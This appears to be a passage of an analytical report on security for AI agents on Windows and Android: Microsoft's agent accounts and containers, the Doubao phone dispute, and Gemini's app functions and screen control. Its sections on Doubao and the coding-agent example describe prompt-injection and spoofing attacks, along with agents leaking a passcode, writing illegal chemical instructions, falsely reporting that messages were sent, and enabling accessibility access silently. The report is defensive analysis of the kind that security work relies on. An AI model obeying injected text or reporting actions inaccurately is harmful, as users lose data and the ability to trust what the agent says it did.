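The researchers mostly used the recommended default settings and enabled Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation advises. They ran each assistant in a virtual machine and reset it before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the forbidden action took place. The attacker either sent the assistant messages or supplied a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

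| Protection under attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox around the host and the agent's own files | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrity of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
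| Successful attacks in total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, because those assistants lacked the features the attacks needed. Of the four assistants, NemoClaw is closest to Microsoft's later approach. Its container stopped four of the five attacks on the host and the agent's own files, but none of the five that crossed between users, skills or memory inside the container. Some of the attacks inside the container matter less on a personal PC, because they need a second person who is allowed to message the assistant.

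The researchers attribute these failures to the architecture rather than the model, and their follow-up tests partly support this. When they replaced Qwen3.5-122B with GPT-5.5, IronClaw's failures fell only from seven to six, while OpenClaw's fell from sixteen to five. A better model therefore seems to help most when little else protects the agent. However, the researchers did not adapt the attacks that failed against OpenClaw to the new model, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

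### A separate account for each agent

Microsoft published four principles for agents in *Securing AI agents on Windows* on 16 October 2025: agents should have their own accounts, start with limited privileges, carry a signature from a trusted source, and handle data only for clearly defined purposes. The first product to apply these principles was Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in apps on the PC. Microsoft released it to volunteers in the Windows Insider program the following month.

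Copilot Actions runs under a standard account that Windows creates for the agent. Each file in Windows has an access control list that sets what each account may do with it. Because the agent has its own account, these lists can block it from files that the user can open, whereas an agent running in the user's account would have the same access as the user. The user can share a folder with the agent's account as they would with a relative who uses the same PC.

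The agent also gets a workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can operate apps there while the user works on the main desktop, and it has only a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks. Windows treats the agent much like a second user, so early testers shutting down the PC could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

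Separate accounts fill two of the gaps that Li and colleagues identified. The agent has its own identity, and Windows can record its actions under that identity instead of relying on a log that the agent can rewrite. Microsoft says in the support document *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) that Windows should be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident log.

In the same document, Microsoft warns that cross-prompt injection, its name for indirect prompt injection, could lead an agent to leak data or install malware, and advises people to understand these risks before enabling an agent. Running the agent under a separate account limits what it can reach but does not make the model better at recognising the attack.

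### Consent for six personal folders

One of the October principles was that an agent would get only the resources the user explicitly allowed. But according to the same announcement, Copilot Actions could access personal folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures during the preview, and needed further authorisation only for files elsewhere. On 18 November Windows Latest (2025), a news site, reported that turning on the experimental features gave agents permission to read and change files in these four folders and in Music and Videos.

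Microsoft then added a consent step to newer preview versions of Windows, which prompt the user before an agent opens the six folders. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Windows Latest reported in December that Microsoft had updated its documentation after the site asked about the folders, and that the earlier text had implied automatic access.

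Consent is still fairly coarse, because each of the three options applies to all six folders together. A user who wants an agent to sort photographs may also be giving it access to the tax returns in Documents. Choosing "always" gives the agent lasting access that later tasks may not need, but being asked every time can become tiresome. Pirch and colleagues warn that users who tire of approval requests tend to grant too much, and that malicious skills can exploit this.

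Microsoft could make this change quickly because the feature was experimental and off by default. The separate account also already existed, so Windows could block access to the folders without changing how the user's other programs worked.

### Connectors for outside tools

An agent often reaches apps and services through MCP servers, the small programs that offer it tools. In May 2025 Microsoft announced requirements that servers would have to meet before Windows listed them. Developers would have to sign the code, so that Microsoft could trace and revoke it, and a server could not change its tool definitions while running. The rule against changing definitions makes it harder to carry out one kind of tool poisoning, in which a harmless-looking tool is later given a malicious description.

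In November, *Preparing for what's next* (2025) introduced a preview of the registry on each PC and a proxy between apps and the servers. Windows can use the proxy to request consent, keep records and apply containment. Under the default policy, the registry offers only servers that developers have packaged, signed and prepared to run under an agent account. Developers may bypass the checks for testing, and IT departments can choose the policy for their machines.

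According to Microsoft's documentation, a contained server runs in a separate session under an agent account and has no direct access to the user's settings, stored passwords or open windows. It can use the internet and run programs in its own environment. It can also read certain user files if the user agrees.

That permission belongs to the host app, through which the user works with the agent, not to the server that requested it. If the user allows a document tool to read their files, every other server that the same app uses gets access too. A poorly written calendar tool could therefore receive files that the user meant to share only with the document tool. A contained server can still meet the three conditions of the lethal trifecta: access to user files, internet access and exposure to text from strangers. Separate consent for each server would be closer to the least privilege that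 Microsoft promised in May.

Some servers come as MCP bundles, which could not run in the contained session during the preview. To use them, a user had to turn on a setting that reduced protections and, Microsoft warns, could expose the device to additional threats.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

The agent workspace was designed around Copilot Actions and similar agents. Developers of other agents needed something they could use in their own products, and on 2 June 2026 Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy listing the files and network addresses the agent needs, and MXC applies it through a suitable kind of container. The agent cannot change the policy, so it cannot grant itself more access.

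Microsoft described three main kinds of isolation on the PC. The first two were due in early preview soon after the announcement, and micro-virtual machines were on the roadmap.

| Kind | What it separates | Cost or limitation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | A program, such as code the model has just written, from files and network addresses outside the policy | Fast and light, but too restrictive for many long-running processes or for desktop automation | The program shares the Windows kernel, so a kernel flaw may let it escape |
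| Session isolation | The agent's desktop, clipboard, windows and input from the user's, under a separate account | Needs its own account and session; the first release could not run interactive apps | The kernel is still shared, and the agent can misuse any files it has permission to open |
| Micro-virtual machine | The agent's code from the main Windows kernel, by means of a hypervisor | Has to run a small system of its own, although it is lighter than a full virtual machine | A hypervisor flaw, or misuse of folders and connections that the policy allows |

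Process isolation suits a coding agent that runs many short commands, because a developer would notice a delay before each one. Session isolation deals with desktop attacks such as imitating another app's window or injecting keystrokes into it. Microsoft recommends micro-virtual machines for riskier work, such as running untrusted code or processing sensitive data. It notes that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, so the program inside may search for a way out.

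Companies can also use Windows 365 for Agents to run an agent on a separate PC in Microsoft's cloud. A compromised agent then damages a disposable machine instead of the employee's own, but the company has to make the data the agent works with available in the cloud.

GitHub's Copilot CLI was an early user of process isolation. OpenClaw used MXC to run its main components on Windows, and Nvidia built its OpenShell software on it. OpenAI was exploring the use of MXC with Codex. For agents that already had users, adding isolation was a fairly minor retrofit, because the developer could put a boundary around generated code without rewriting the agent.

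The preview was unfinished. Origin, which published an annotated study of the source code, quotes Microsoft's warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently." Many kinds of container still needed an experimental setting. InfoQ (2026) noted reports of overly permissive policies. Microsoft said in its announcement that process isolation restricted network domains, but the project's GitHub page listed host filtering as not yet supported on Windows. Microsoft made MXC generally available in October 2026.

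### Updating a website inside a container

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, uses the example of a coding agent that a developer has asked to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's repository, the folder that holds its code, and to use the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it does not need to change that configuration.

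Without a container, the agent might break the live site, even with no attacker involved, by editing the server configuration as the quickest way to finish its task. The edit could be sensible given that task and still go beyond what the developer intended.

With a container, the policy gives the agent read and write access to the repository and read-only access to the configuration. When the agent tries to save a change to the configuration, Windows checks the request against the policy and refuses it. Windows should also refuse if the agent tries again through the shell, a plugin or a program it has just written, because the check applies to the whole process, not just one tool.

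Containment works only for the code that runs inside the boundary. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes keeping the coding agent in the user's session while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. This keeps the agent responsive and is easier to add to an existing product. But a plugin that stays in the user's session still has the user's authority, so the developer has to make sure nothing important is left outside the containers. MXC can also contain the whole agent, which gives stronger protection but is more likely to interfere with something the agent needs.

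### Harm that stays inside the policy

Now suppose the agent reads a bug report in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to add a malicious script to the website. The container allows the agent to change the repository, so the change succeeds. When the developer publishes the site, the script runs on visitors' computers, outside the container. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the container, because the script leaves it as part of the agent's ordinary output.

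Read-only access protects the configuration file from changes, but the agent could still leak its contents. If the file contains a password, an injected instruction could tell the agent to copy the password into a public page or send it to a network address that the policy allows.

The developer can reduce these risks by reviewing changes before publishing them, keeping passwords out of the configuration, and allowing access to as few network addresses as possible. Version control keeps earlier copies of the code, so deletions in a repository are fairly easy to undo. Most people have no such history for their Documents folder, so the same container would give a home user less protection against an agent that deletes the wrong files.

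A container also depends on a good policy, which is hard to write when an agent chooses its actions as it goes. Developers have a steady reason to allow too much, because an overly strict policy makes the task fail until they widen it, while an overly loose one causes no visible problem until an attack succeeds.

### The case for limiting damage

Microsoft argues for containers without assuming that the model can resist every injection. It wrote in its October announcement, "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Pirch and colleagues start from the same assumption, as does David C. On this view, a container succeeds if it keeps an attacker out of the rest of the computer, even if the attacker can spoil one project.

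This is a reasonable goal, and probably the best an operating system can do without knowing what the user meant. It also helps with ordinary mistakes and malicious tools, which resistance to prompt injection would not stop. The NemoClaw experiment gives some evidence that it works, since the container blocked most attacks on the host even though the model was cooperating with the attacker.

The protection a container gives depends on what the agent can still reach inside it. Coding suits containers because a project usually sits in one folder and needs a few known tools. A personal assistant is harder to confine because it is useful mainly when it can read mail, documents and calendars. If the container includes the user's documents and an internet connection, an attacker may have no reason to escape it. The container would still protect system files and stored passwords, but many people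 would consider having their letters published worse than having to reinstall Windows.

Microsoft's antivirus software, Defender, also looks for prompt injection and other threats to agents in real time. Detection can catch attacks that a container would permit, but it can also miss new ones, so it gives weaker assurance than denying the agent permission to open a file.

Neither measure tracks what an agent does with data after reading it, which is the aim of information-flow control.

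### Finding agents that companies did not approve

By late 2026 many employees had installed agents without asking their IT departments. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft announced controls to find and restrict these agents. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), summarising a report in Dark Reading, lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot among the 60 types of agent that administrators can detect.

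The controls connect MXC with products that companies already use. Agent 365 keeps an inventory of agents, Intune manages employees' devices, and Entra manages employees' accounts. According to *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), Intune marks a PC as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent, and Entra then blocks the PC from company data. Companies have long handled PCs with outdated software or no disk encryption in the same way. Approved agents run in MXC under Intune policies.

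Burgerhout notes that the Intune feature is still in preview. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that policies for managing MXC's process containers through Intune were coming "soon", so the containers became generally available before some of the tools for managing them. Meanwhile, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May, according to Microsoft (2026).

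Blocking a PC from company data is a blunt response to one unapproved program, but it gives employees a strong reason to remove the program. Because containment was added late, a company now has to search for agents already running in employees' accounts before it can decide which to contain.

### Older mechanisms and consumer defaults

Most of the barriers in Microsoft's design are older than language models. Access control lists date from Windows NT in the 1990s. Origin's study found that MXC uses AppContainer, a sandbox that Microsoft introduced for Windows 8 apps, and Job Objects, which apply limits to a group of processes. MXC uses Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, for stronger isolation. The new work is mostly connecting these parts to agents and giving developers one policy format for them.

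| Protection | Older parts | New part | What a consumer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent account and workspace | User accounts, access control lists, separate sessions | Accounts and desktops for agents, with settings for each agent | Off by default in the preview; an administrator can turn it on for everyone who uses the PC |
| Tool registry and proxy | Code signing, app packages | A common route to MCP servers | Containment by default for servers that use the registry and meet its requirements |
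| Execution Containers | AppContainer, Job Objects, Hyper-V | One policy format and developer kit | Protection only in agents whose developers have adopted it |
| Injection detection | Defender antivirus | Detection of attacks on agents | Available to people who use Defender as their main antivirus |
| Discovery and blocking | Device management, compliance rules | An inventory of agents on each PC | Designed for organisations |

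Reusing old mechanisms has advantages. Security researchers have examined them for years, and Microsoft could add agent accounts in months because Windows could already isolate users from each other. But these mechanisms still cannot distinguish an action the user prompted from one a stranger prompted.

Keeping the experimental features off protects people who don't want agents, but does little for someone who installs one from elsewhere. Windows treats a new coding agent as an ordinary desktop program. If its developer has not adopted MXC, the agent starts with the user's authority, as desktop programs have for decades. Microsoft could contain every program by default, but much existing software would stop working. User Account Control, which prompts for administrator rights, caused a similar problem in Windows Vista. For now, the safest arrangement on a home PC requires the user to choose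 a contained agent and give it few files, which is a lot to expect of someone who installed it to save time.

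## The Doubao phone: an assistant that reads the screen and taps for the user

Android restricts a downloaded app more tightly than Windows restricts a desktop program, so an assistant cannot press another app's buttons without special access. The Chinese manufacturer ZTE gave that access to Doubao, an assistant made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, on the Nubia M153, a phone released on 1 December 2025. A user could ask Doubao to order something online, track parcels across several shopping apps or reply to a message, and it would open the apps and tap through them.

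ByteDance needed a manufacturer's help to do this. According to *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), the larger phone makers had their own models and would not open the core of their systems to Doubao. ZTE's Nubia brand, which sold few phones, saw a chance to recover and prepared about 30,000 units of the M153 as a technical preview. Lv, Li and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the phone cost 3,499 yuan ($495) and was available only to developers and people in the industry.

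### Accessibility access and INJECT_EVENTS

An assistant can read and operate apps that weren't built to work with it by using Android's accessibility services, which exist for people who have difficulty seeing or touching the screen. Any developer can write an accessibility service, but normally the user has to turn it on in the phone's settings. Because malware abuses these services, many apps check for them as a warning sign.

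Consent to this access can be weak. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute of six phones with AI agents. The agents turned on accessibility access without notifying the user, and could then see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the access off after the task, but others left it on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

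The M153 relied on a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software insert taps and keystrokes into the input that Android delivers to apps. Android reserves it for software signed by the manufacturer, so a user cannot grant it to a downloaded app. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists separate permissions for reading the screen, including READ_FRAME_BUFFER, which captures the picture on the display. Press reports often describe INJECT_EVENTS as the permission for both. Doubao could also run apps on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, while the user did something else on the real one.

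An injected tap reaches an app by the same route as a tap from a finger, and Android has no standard way for an agent to identify itself to an app. The app may detect indirect signs of automation, but it cannot tell from them whether the phone's owner gave the order. To a bank, an assistant checking a balance could look much like a criminal controlling the phone remotely. Zou and colleagues explain that the app's developer therefore has to either block the agent entirely or weaken the app's defences against malware.

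### The first week

On 3 December, users reported that WeChat had logged them out after Doubao tried to operate it, and had shown a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, is hard to live without in China. The WeChat team said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered existing security controls. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank showed warnings that prompted users to disable Doubao before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its payment affiliate Alipay and the shopping app Pinduoduo also blocked the assistant.

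ByteDance replied that no hacking was involved. It acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission, but said that Doubao could use it only after the user authorised it. It also said that the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity, and that ByteDance would not store screen content in the cloud for training. DoNews' *豆包手机助手*, a list of dated reports on the product, adds that users had to start the simulated tapping themselves and could interrupt it.

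ByteDance nevertheless stopped Doubao from operating WeChat, and on 5 December it restricted the assistant's use in financial apps, in some games, and for score-farming (collecting an app's rewards through automated activity). Resellers had asked as much as 10,000 yuan for an M153. After the blocks, the price fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅's *「豆包二代手机」 幕后* (2026).

### Security, or control of customers

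People who took the security explanation seriously pointed out that an attacker who took over Doubao alone could see the screen and act in almost any app. Sacks reports that for tasks that needed planning, Doubao also uploaded a screenshot at each step for processing in the cloud. Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, publicly questioned whether this was safe.

ByteDance responded that it did not keep the images on its servers or use them to train models. Doubao's long-term memory was off by default and stored preferences on the phone. But a widely shared video showed a user's bank balance appearing on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. Synchronised chat history might explain this without any use of the data for training, but a copy would still have left the phone. As with Recall, the user's consent did not cover other people whose messages were on the screen.

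Others saw a fight over customers. An agent that orders dinner does not look at advertisements or browse recommendations, so the food app loses some of the attention it sells and becomes easier to replace. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake." Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, described a struggle among phone makers, model developers and app companies for access to private data.

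Alipay's next product gives some support to the commercial explanation. In June 2026 it introduced its own agent, Abao, which works in the small apps that merchants offer inside Alipay. 虎嗅's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026), a comparison of Chinese agents, explains that Abao reads the screen and simulates taps when a merchant has not connected its service through MCP. Turning on the AI version authorises Abao to use all the merchants' services by default, although payments and medical insurance need separate confirmation. Alipay therefore did not object to screen automation in itself. But it runs the platform that these merchants use, so it can identify them and settle responsibility in advance, whereas ByteDance had no such arrangement with Alipay.

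Both explanations can be true. A bank has good reason to block taps whose source it cannot identify, and Tencent would have a commercial reason to keep ByteDance out of WeChat even if every tap carried a verified signature.

### Four stages of attack

Zou and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested Doubao without access to its code or model. They divided an agent's work into four stages: establishing who is involved, perceiving the screen, reasoning about the task, and acting.

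| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Imitations of WeChat and Gmail on the phone | Doubao opened the imitations when the user requested the real apps |
| Perception | Misleading buttons and links, including one in a phishing email | Doubao misidentified them, and followed the email link without checking where it led |
| Reasoning | A false notice placed over Gmail on the virtual display | Doubao accepted the notice as part of its task and clicked it |
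| Action | Requests to move money, delete email and forward a message | Doubao refused the first two, but forwarded a message that contained a verification code |

Doubao's clearest failure was in how it identified apps. According to the researchers, it relied on icons, names and links instead of the developer's cryptographic signature, which every Android app carries and an imitation cannot copy.

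The action stage had more protection. Doubao avoided many banking and messaging apps, and apps could block its screenshots by flagging sensitive windows, much as Signal does against Recall. Doubao held a permission that, according to the researchers, would let it capture flagged windows, so the list of permissions overstates what it did in practice. The protections blocked a page completely or not at all, whatever the task. Doubao could not help with a flagged page even when the user wanted it to, but it could press any button on other pages.

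The researchers' tests do not fully support some of their claims about reasoning. The researchers argue that Doubao mixes trusted and untrusted text in one input and that an attacker could plant false facts in its memory. Both claims are plausible because other agents have the same weaknesses, but the researchers could not observe how Doubao assembled its input.

### What the 42% measures

The team also ran 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents, on Doubao's standard version and on a Pro version that does more reasoning in the cloud. Of the 35 low-risk tasks, the standard version completed 26 and the Pro version 27. Of the 45 high-risk tasks, the standard version took the harmful action in 19 (42.2%) and the Pro version in 18 (40.0%).

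Thirty-five of the high-risk tasks tested whether the agent would do something unethical, offensive, biased or harmful to privacy, so these figures, which the paper calls attack success rates, do not measure the chance that a stranger can hijack the phone. Only ten tasks contained an indirect prompt injection, and both versions resisted all ten. With so few tests, the true success rate of such injections could still be around a quarter.

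The researchers suspect that ByteDance had only patched known injection patterns. As evidence, they describe a test in which the user asked Doubao to complete a memo and it filled in instructions for making an illegal chemical, despite a warning in the text. The failure is serious, but it involves harmful content in a task the user had requested, so it is weak evidence of whether a stranger's text could redirect the agent. Another test is closer to the privacy problems of an inbox assistant. A memo included a passcode and a note to leave it out of any message, but Doubao sent the passcode anyway.

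The researchers conclude that the screen limits such agents more than the model does, because the Pro version did only slightly better than the standard one. A difference of one task in each group is too small to establish this. Their examples are more persuasive. On a phone without a SIM card, both versions reported sending a text message even though the screen showed an error. In another task, Doubao waited for a list of Bluetooth devices to settle, but the list kept refreshing. The standard version took more than seven minutes on average to do a low-risk task.

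Testing one product can show that a kind of attack works, but not how often it would work on other phones. The researchers say they chose Doubao for its abilities and deep integration, not because it was uniquely insecure. They also propose Aura, a replacement for screen-based agents, which gives them some reason to emphasise the flaws. Any agent that recognises apps by appearance would have the same identity problem, but better training or new restrictions could change the 42% figure. ByteDance had already been updating its protections. In February 2026 it dismissed claims of a security flaw as malicious exaggeration and said it had strengthened its defences.

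### When the agent and the person see different things

A user who watches an agent work as a safeguard may not see the same screen as the agent. In the test with the false Gmail notice, the notice appeared only on Doubao's virtual display, so someone who opened Gmail on the real screen would have found nothing wrong. The attack required a malicious app to which the user had already granted overlay and accessibility privileges. Such an app could do a lot of harm without Doubao, so the test is stronger evidence that agents are hard to supervise than that they give attackers new powers.

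Accessibility data creates a different mismatch because its labels and descriptions, which are meant for screen readers, do not have to match the visible text. An app can therefore give the agent words that a sighted user never sees. Deivasigamani and colleagues used this channel in the attacks described earlier.

Screenshots avoid hidden labels, but the model may overlook a warning in small print, and the screen can change between the screenshot and the tap. A screenshot also includes more than the task needs. If a private message arrives while the agent is booking a ticket, the screenshot captures the notification, and the agent cannot avoid reading it.

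### A second phone and a right to refuse

The M153 sold out and ZTE did not continue it, but ByteDance set up a dedicated phone team. In July 2026 Chinese regulators registered the assistant and its on-device model, and ZTE presented a successor, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026) reports that the phone received approval on 1 September to connect to Chinese networks. It launched later that month at a starting price of 5,999 yuan, according to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026).

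The new Doubao can do more than the old one. It can search the photos, text messages and notes on the phone, and run tasks automatically at a set time or place, according to *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026), a report on the launch by the technology site Zhidx. ByteDance added a fingerprint check to the button that starts the assistant and set graded limits on what the agent may operate. The fingerprint check protects against someone else picking up the phone, but not against hostile text in a task that the owner has started. Anyone is also less likely to be watching when a task is scheduled. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that operating other apps was still a beta feature.

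The main concession to developers was the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which ByteDance published on 14 September. *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), from the news site Ifeng (凤凰网), sets out its terms. A developer can allow Doubao to operate an app, refuse completely, or forbid particular actions such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually add apps whose developers had not refused.

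Many developers refused. Alibaba and Tencent apps were among the refusals when the notice period ended on 14 October, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝* (2026). Days later, *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by 央视新闻, the news service of state broadcaster CCTV, put the total at more than 100 apps. People could still use these apps by hand. The report compared SAEP to robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website search engines may collect. In the same report, Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that a standard declaration would spare ByteDance from negotiating separately over millions of apps, and that disputes would take place before the agent starts work.

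Critics objected to treating silence as consent. 虎嗅's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that Doubao still has INJECT_EVENTS, so a refusal works only because ByteDance honours it. It contrasts SAEP with a new standard that forbids financial agents to read or operate a financial app's screen without the institution's permission. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, helped write that standard.

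### China's rules for built-in agents

On the day the M153 went on sale, an industry committee on cloud computing standards published guidelines under which agents must not imitate the user to get around an app's verification measures. But Lv and colleagues noted that a system requiring permission from both the user and the app would take time to establish.

In November 2026 China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Manufacturers have to test the agent as part of network approval and assess whether criminals could use it for fraud, according to a summary in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). They also have to report major changes and have the device retested.

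*AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online article reposted by 东方财富网, explains further requirements. Each agent should have a unique identity code, based on national standards published earlier in the year. Manufacturers must submit plans for updating agents on phones already in use, and experts review the results before the general release. App stores are to encourage developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may call their apps. An agent may not force access to an app whose developer has not declared consent.

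If the ministry applies this last rule to simulated taps, a developer's silence would count as a refusal, which would reverse SAEP's default. The identity code only partly addresses the first gap that Zou and colleagues found. It helps establish which company is responsible for an agent, but for a bank to accept some automated taps and reject others, Android would also have to attach the code to each tap in a form that the bank's app could verify.

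### What a screenshot leaves out

Using the screen as the interface let ByteDance, a newcomer, support a wide range of apps from the first day without negotiating direct connections with their developers. Such agreements can take a long time to reach, and some developers would never have signed one. The method also works with old apps that nobody plans to update.

Android keeps track of which app drew a window, who signed that app, and which app sent a notification. A screenshot doesn't preserve this information, so Doubao's model has to guess it from appearance. Anyone who controls part of the screen can make that part look like something else. Rules that depend on where data came from are also hard to apply without this information.

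ByteDance and ZTE could restore some of it without redesigning the phone. Doubao could check an app's signature, which Android already stores, before opening the app. It could also attach the app's name to every screenshot and leave out notifications. Within an app, though, Android generally cannot identify which words in a chat or on a shopping page came from a stranger. Only the app's developer can label those words reliably, or offer declared functions that make the screenshot unnecessary. ByteDance would therefore need help from developers, whose cooperation it had tried to do without. Many have already refused to let Doubao operate their apps.

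## Gemini on Android: app functions, screen control and European access rules

Google is better placed than ByteDance to win developers' cooperation because it controls Android and its main app store. In February 2026, Google (2026) presented two ways for its assistant, Gemini, to work in other companies' apps. Developers can declare functions for Gemini to call, or Gemini can operate an app through its screen. Android also has a smaller model, Gemini Nano, which runs on the phone and can summarise or proofread text for apps.

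Calling another app's functions and controlling its screen both require permissions that an ordinary downloaded app cannot get. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open this access to rival assistants, and Google has appealed.

### Functions that developers declare

AppFunctions works on Android 16 and later. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a developer marks parts of an app's code as functions, such as "create note" or "send message", and describes what each one does and what details it needs. Android indexes these descriptions. Gemini searches the index, picks a function, fills in the details from the user's request and calls the function. Google compares the app to an MCP server on the phone. Apple's App Intents serve a similar purpose to AppFunctions.

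Developers choose which functions to offer, but Google also controls access. To call another app's functions, an assistant needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission, which Android grants only to authorised system assistants. A downloaded game therefore cannot use a messaging app's functions to send messages. In May 2026 Google was still testing the connection with Gemini privately. By the end of November it had a developer preview, in which only chosen testers could use an app's functions with Gemini until the app's connection was published.

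When Gemini calls an app function, the app receives only the details that Gemini puts into the call. In one of Google's examples, a user asks Gemini to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The shopping app gets the ingredients but not the email. Gemini has to read what the email app returns, which exposes it to prompt injection. Declared functions only limit what Gemini can do afterwards.

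What the user sees depends on the assistant and the app. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, a developer can declare whether an app supports user control at the time of a call. Google does not describe a system dialog that appears for every call.

### Screen control on a virtual display

Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how an assistant operates apps that lack suitable functions. A preinstalled assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and Android allows only one session at a time. The first time the assistant tries to use an app, Android shows a permission dialog, then runs the app on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots, selects an action, and sends taps, swipes and text.

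This resembles Doubao's use of INJECT_EVENTS, but Android limits the access to a session and to particular apps. Google also identifies apps more reliably than Doubao did. Siddiqui (2026) found in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Gemini can automate an app only if the app is on Google's list and its signing certificate matches the one from the Play Store.

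The permission has three settings: always allow, ask every time, and don't allow. 9to5Google found that "ask every time" was the default in a test version of Android 16. Users can watch the virtual display, stop the task or take over. If they switch to another app, a notification they cannot dismiss shows that Gemini is still working.

The virtual display separates Gemini's work from what the user is doing, but it does not stop Google from receiving the screenshots. According to text that 9to5Google found in a test version of the Google app, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services if the user has turned on a setting called Keep Activity. A screenshot of a delivery app could include a home address, past orders and messages from a courier.

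Gemini can operate apps without any changes from their developers. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, developers control AppFunctions, while the preinstalled assistant controls screen automation. ByteDance's SAEP protocol, by comparison, lets developers refuse automation or forbid particular actions.

Google released screen automation in March 2026 with six apps, including Uber and Starbucks. By 12 November its list had 134 apps, 20 of which appeared only in an experimental version of Android. Some listed apps, such as Microsoft Word, did not yet work with the feature. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in November Google extended the beta to adults in Britain, India and Japan with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26. The beta was already available in the United States and South Korea.

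Some protections came after the release. In *Android's Agentic Future*, a statement the press covered in May, Google said it was still adding new safeguards to Android against prompt injection, for tasks in which Gemini takes action. It also promised per-app settings later in the year, and a record of which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used.

### A model without direct internet access

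Apps use Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service that Google (2024) introduced to run the model safely and protect privacy. An app sends text to AICore, which runs the model on the phone and returns the answer. The user normally sees only the result, such as a summary or a suggested reply.

Android isolates AICore from all other software packages except certain system packages. Google can change the list of exceptions only through a full Android update, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. AICore cannot connect to the internet directly, even to download a new model. Google also says AICore keeps requests separate and does not store them.

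AICore follows an earlier Google design for processing sensitive data from the phone's sensors and screen. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes an isolated environment whose features can contact outside servers only through Private Compute Services, a separate open-source component. Researchers can inspect its code to see what it can send.

These limits make AICore the best isolated of the three methods, partly because it does the least. A hostile message could make Gemini Nano write a false summary, but the model would still have no permission to press buttons in other apps. The isolation ends when AICore returns the summary to the app, which can send it to its own servers if it has internet access. Google's *About Android AICore* says that sensitive information never goes to the cloud or to Google, but this applies only to processing in AICore, not to every Gemini product.

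### Booking a ride by each route

Google gives "Book a ride to the airport" as an example of screen automation. The ride company could also declare one function that returns a price and another that makes the booking.

| | Declared functions | Screen automation |
|---|---|---|
| What Gemini reads | Function descriptions, the price and the arrival time | Screenshots, which may include saved addresses, past trips, advertisements and a driver's messages |
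| What Gemini can touch | The two functions, using the details they accept | Any button or text field it can reach in the app |
| What Android can check | Which assistant is calling which function | Which assistant is using which app, but not what a tap means |
| What the ride company can check | The destination and price in the call, before it books | The same details as for a person's booking, without a clear sign that Gemini entered them |
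| Where confirmation can go | Before the booking function runs | At the last screen, if Gemini stops there |

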